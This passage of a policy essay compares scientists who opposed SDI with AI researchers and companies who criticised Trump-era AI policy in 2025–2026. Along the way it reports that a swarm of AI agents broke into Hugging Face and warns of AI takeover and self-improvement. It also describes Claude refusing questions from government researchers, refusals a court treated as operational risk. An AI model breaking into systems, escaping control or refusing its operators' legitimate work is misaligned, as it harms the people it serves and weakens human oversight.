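Results from the public cannot show even whether officials would react more or less strongly to a scientist's advocacy. Officials may know the scientist personally, and they can hire an expert to check his work, which should make them rely less on his politics. Donald Kerr of Los Alamos, for example, could describe UCS's mistakes in detail and still thank it for raising the right questions. But officials may also have staked their careers on the policy the scientist is attacking, which probably makes them rely more on his politics.

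One of Zhang's findings may still apply to the SDI scientists. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were already sure of it. If officials reacted similarly, UCS had little trust left to lose with them by 1985, because its views were already well known. Officials would not have expected weapons designers to oppose the programme, so the laboratory scientists who signed the Open Letter would have risked more but may also have been more persuasive.

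Zhang also discusses models in which people who are unsure of a source judge it by how well its messages fit what they already believe. If so, a physicist who told an official who believed in SDI that it would fail would lose credibility even if he spoke privately and never campaigned. Pielke's distinction between advocates and brokers would then matter less than it seems. But SDIO accepted Cunningham's warning about fast-burning missiles more readily, which weakly suggests that officials also care who delivers a warning.

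Trust is only part of a scientist's standing with officials. Hicks complained of "disloyalty", and he could have believed a computer scientist's doubts about SDI's software and still wanted to stop the scientist's grant. An experiment that measured only whether officials trusted the scientist would not detect this.

A better test would give officials and congressional staff the same technical memorandum but vary what they are told about its author. Some might be told that he had taken no public position, others that he had signed a petition against the policy, and others that he had endorsed the president's opponent. The researchers would then ask the readers whether they accepted the memorandum's numbers, would invite the author to a meeting and would approve his next grant.

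## AI scientists who oppose their government's AI policy in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax and told "traitors" to beware. Two weeks later he signed an agreement at the White House with the companies whose leaders had warned of the danger. Reagan never attacked SDI's critics so harshly or accommodated them so far. Anthropic is the clearest case of an AI developer losing government business, but it lost that business over limits on the military use of its models, more than six months before its chief executive called for slower development. Its treatment shows that an administration can punish a company for refusing its terms, but is little evidence of what a scientist risks by signing a letter.

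### No single programme to oppose

SDI had an office, a budget and a declared purpose, and its critics could ask Congress to shrink it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a list of measures for federal agencies, mostly about removing rules, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. It has no research budget of its own, and critics of American AI policy have no comparable programme to ask Congress to shrink.

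The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered that November, looks more like SDI. The Energy Department runs it, and Trump's order compares its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, a use that many critics of the AI industry favor. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, urged Trump to direct the mission at cancer and urged AI companies to stop racing to build systems that improve themselves. According to the piece, developers had promised the mission $2.4 billion worth of computing power.

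In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, but Trump uses the word for AI in general. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the Force is supposed to coordinate federal agencies so that the United States keeps its lead.

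Private companies own the most capable models and provide most of the money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This is more than five times what Congress gave the Pentagon for SDI over the program's first five years, or roughly double when adjusted for inflation.

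Private ownership also changes what critics need from Congress. SDI's opponents wanted Congress to withhold money, so a deadlock would at least have kept the programme from growing. AI critics mostly want the government to impose new limits. Anews' *I am the hoax buster* (2026) described Congress as apparently deadlocked on AI in September, which left the companies free to continue. AI critics could therefore have excellent standing with half of Congress and still not get the limits they want.

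### The calls for a slowdown

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and the public accepts it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers, including Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. One signer, who had worked in AI for more than three decades, wrote in Asia Times that superintelligence had become "a concrete engineering goal for the coming decade", set by "a privileged few".

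Because Bannon signed the statement, an official could hardly call it a Democratic document. But Penzias's complaint about the UCS appeal also applies to it, because many signers had no particular knowledge of AI.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" had more expert support. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. That month 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the letter, which asked the government to build the means to pace AI development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November Townhall put the number of signers at more than 1,300.

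These employees are the closest counterparts to the laboratory scientists who signed the Open Letter to Congress in 1986. Both groups had inside knowledge, and neither promised to give anything up. The campus boycotters of 1985 would have found signing a letter without giving anything up inadequate. In their pledge, as printed in *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), they warned that researchers who opposed SDI but worked on it anyway would contribute to its "political acceptance". An AI engineer who signs the letter and then goes back to training the next model faces the same objection. He can answer, as physicists could in 1985, that a less careful colleague would replace him.

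Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and issued a public warning in early September. According to RedState's *Trump* (2026), he warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

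On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over "the entire internet", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei.

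No comparable group opposed SDI. The nearest equivalent would have been the heads of Lockheed, Boeing and TRW jointly asking Reagan to let them build the missile defense system more slowly.

### How Trump and his allies replied

Trump dismissed the fear of extinction on 13 September, two days before Amodei's essay, telling reporters in Ireland that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". The next day he published six posts on the subject. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, described a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel".

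His posts interpret the warnings in every partisan way that an official might have interpreted those of SDI's critics. He associated the warnings with a foreign rival, and Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The known remarks by Reagan's officials about scientists who opposed SDI are much milder, and Reagan directed his own charge of Soviet influence at the nuclear freeze movement.

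The Democratic label fits the critics badly. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites polls from that month in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent of both Trump's voters and his Democratic opponent's thought this almost certain. Sixty per cent of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Most of the public supported Reagan when physicists doubted his missile defence plan, but Trump disagreed with both the experts and the voters.

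Trump's main argument was that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that slowing down would waste the American lead over China. Thiessen (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *The AI danger that matters most?*, relying partly on Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more of them. But better AI helps build better AI, so a country that falls behind might never catch up.

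Amodei starts from the same premise and draws the opposite conclusion, as does *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The paper argues that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have strong reason to prevent this, by force if necessary, and that a race also raises the risk that nobody controls the superintelligence. Thiessen's argument is strongest if China would keep racing while the United States slowed down. It is weaker against Amodei and Altman than against a campaigner for an immediate American halt, because Amodei and Altman also wanted international coordination.

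Trump also argued that Washington already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He was willing to use that power to restrain an AI company, but he wanted to choose when. On 2 June he directed officials to set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

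Trump's allies questioned the critics' motives. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), they see the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download. Trump asked why business leaders would request regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

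Trump's question makes self-interest a less likely explanation, since executives gain nothing by ruining their own companies. Sacks's suspicion is more plausible. Strict rules might hurt smaller or open-source competitors more than Anthropic and OpenAI, and an antitrust exemption would let the leading companies agree on how fast to compete. An official would be right to examine such a request closely. But the roughly one thousand employees who signed in July would gain much less from it than the companies' founders, and commercial advantage does not explain why Hinton, who left Google in 2023, wants a ban.

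### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after the posts, Trump and the companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. iDNES.cz reports that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to appoint an independent committee to supervise these teams. The White House said the committee was to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord morally binding.

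Amodei had asked for outside evaluators, and the accord provided something similar, but it did not slow development. The accord resembles Nitze's two tests for SDI, which turned the critics' points into official conditions without the administration conceding that the programme was a mistake. It is unclear how much Amodei's essay influenced the accord. With voters restless and midterm elections five weeks away, Trump may have wanted to be seen doing something about AI.

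The executives still had access to Trump. Altman had met him in Dallas the week before the essay appeared, according to an anonymous source quoted by ABC News, and after endorsing the essay he was due to attend the state dinner for Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The executives had much less credibility with Trump, since he kept rejecting their central claim. Their access also came from running companies that the president needed, so it is weak evidence of how he would receive an independent scientist with the same views.

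### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best-documented loss of eligibility in either period. Harris and Cho describe its history in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a policy brief for Congress. Anthropic put its Claude models on classified government networks in 2024, and in July 2025 it was one of four companies to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. During later negotiations, it asked to exclude two military uses of Claude: fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models were too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans.

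The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had normally kept for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the decision on television in November. He holds roughly the job that Hicks had in 1985, and his complaint was more practical than Hicks's, which was about disloyalty. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying of Anthropic that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction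 than the two exceptions Anthropic described. He argued that relying on a product was a risk if the Pentagon and its suppliers could not use it for their work.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a risk, along with the order to contractors. She found that the Pentagon had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that she called this "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

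The second designation rested on a different law, which the majority read as requiring no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had shown that Claude once refused to answer government researchers' questions, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the court still counted them. The court also rejected the claim of retaliation.

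Michael's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, calling the decision politically motivated. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their point that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, as if he had looked for reasons afterwards. Several of the best-known signers had served Democratic presidents, which an official could hold against them, but the dates are not in dispute. The administration opposed a rehearing, and by 20 November the full court had not decided whether to grant one.

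The dates rule out the slowdown campaign as the original cause. So does the treatment of OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon and kept it after supporting Amodei's call. Anthropic's public statements about its military limits are a likelier cause, although the courts disagreed about this. Anthropic's warnings about AI may still have hurt it later. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank allied with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI to support the Pentagon.

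Anthropic could afford to lose its contract better than most scientists could afford to lose a grant. A physicist who lost his Pentagon grant in 1986 might have had to close his laboratory. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, and by May the company's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year. Claude also became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in other business, but no court has confirmed the figure.

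The Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, citing the Associated Press, reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials spoke only anonymously because they feared reprisals against people still working there. Their fear is evidence of a bad atmosphere, but it does not show that anyone lost a post for criticising policy.

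### Chinese scientists and the talks with Beijing

Some Chinese AI scientists brief the leadership. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, as Gao Wen of Peking University had done in 2018. Xi told the 2025 session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. His remark is weak evidence of Zheng's influence, because Chinese officials had been talking about AI risks for years.

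Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is often described as close to China's leadership. Xi sent him a friendly letter in 2024, but it mainly praised his teaching. Yao also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have met since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

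The Dialogues are much more like Pugwash than UCS. The scientists meet in small groups and publish joint statements addressed to all governments. Beijing officially favours controllable AI, so a Chinese scientist who signs a statement is not defying it, just as Velikhov did not defy Moscow by attacking SDI. A Chinese scientist who publicly opposed his own government's AI programme would be more comparable to Hinton or Coxon.

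It is unknown whether the Chinese advisers have changed any decision. The Soviet case is a reason for caution, because only Kataev's papers revealed how far the government had departed from its physicists' advice in 1985.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI endangered the country's national security, according to Anews. Yet The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Beijing dismissed the warnings from Silicon Valley. Both positions would be consistent with a government that fears American AI more than AI in general.

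After Trump visited China in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, and Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* reports that Washington later proposed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. They did not sign a treaty. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, argued that Xi's visit to Washington in September also produced little of substance. Nobody has shown that scientists in either country brought these talks about.

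### How far the comparison with SDI holds

| | SDI's critics | AI critics |
|---|---|---|
| What they opposed | A government research programme | Private development that the government declines to limit |
| What they needed from Congress | Less money each year | A new law |
| Their position | Mostly in universities, some in laboratories | Many build the technology, and some run the companies |
| Their main technical claim | The shield will not work | AI may work too well for anyone to control |
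| Government money | Important to many of them | Minor for the leading companies |
| Public opinion | Most people thought a shield could work | Most people see a serious risk |
| Known penalties for the critics | No documented loss of grants or clearances | The Pentagon excluded one company |

The two groups' technical claims overlap. SDI's critics also feared partial success, because even a shield that let some missiles through could start an arms race. AI critics also predict a technical failure, since they expect existing methods of control to stop working as the models improve. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan for aligning a superintelligence is, like the claims in the UCS reports, about what engineers cannot do.

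The two cases differ more in their evidence. Nobody could test SDI against a real Soviet attack, so officials could always hope that research would overcome the physicists' objections. AI systems fail in ordinary use, where outsiders can see the failures. After July 2026 the critics could point to a break-in at a company by AI agents, although a sceptic could still reply that this falls far short of destroying humanity.

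Few people have compared AI policy with SDI directly. TechSoda's *The New Star War?* opens with Reagan's 1983 speech and says it ignited an arms race. But much of the Soviet response began before the speech or was planned but never carried out, so SDI is a poor example of one speech starting an arms race. Thiessen rejects what his column calls a "nuclear-style freeze". The phrase recalls the nuclear freeze movement, which McFarlane tried to defeat in 1982.

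Comparisons with nuclear weapons in general are much more common, and just as disputed. Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, does not expect a balance of power to stabilise AI as it did nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the analogy, arguing that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers learning to verify each other's promises. A review of such work, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), finds that researchers often draw concepts and warnings from nuclear history, which does not require the two technologies to be very similar. The SDI dispute can likewise suggest what to look for in an official's behaviour, though it cannot predict how Trump will treat a particular critic.

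The government's need for a critic's expertise probably matters more than any of these technical parallels. By 1 May 2026, two months after it dropped Anthropic, the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems, so in that respect Anthropic was as replaceable as the physicists who refused SDI money. But a company with an unusually capable model can quarrel with the Pentagon and still expect the government to seek its help. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, and Michael said in May that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, was "a separate national security moment".

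An individual researcher has no such protection. Most of the employees who signed the July letter had no government grant to lose, and their employers' leaders soon took a similar position, so the signers may have risked little. University AI scientists who rely on federal money are closer to the boycotters of 1985. A fair test of the common account would compare how grant applications fared for those who publicly opposed the administration and for equally good researchers who did not.
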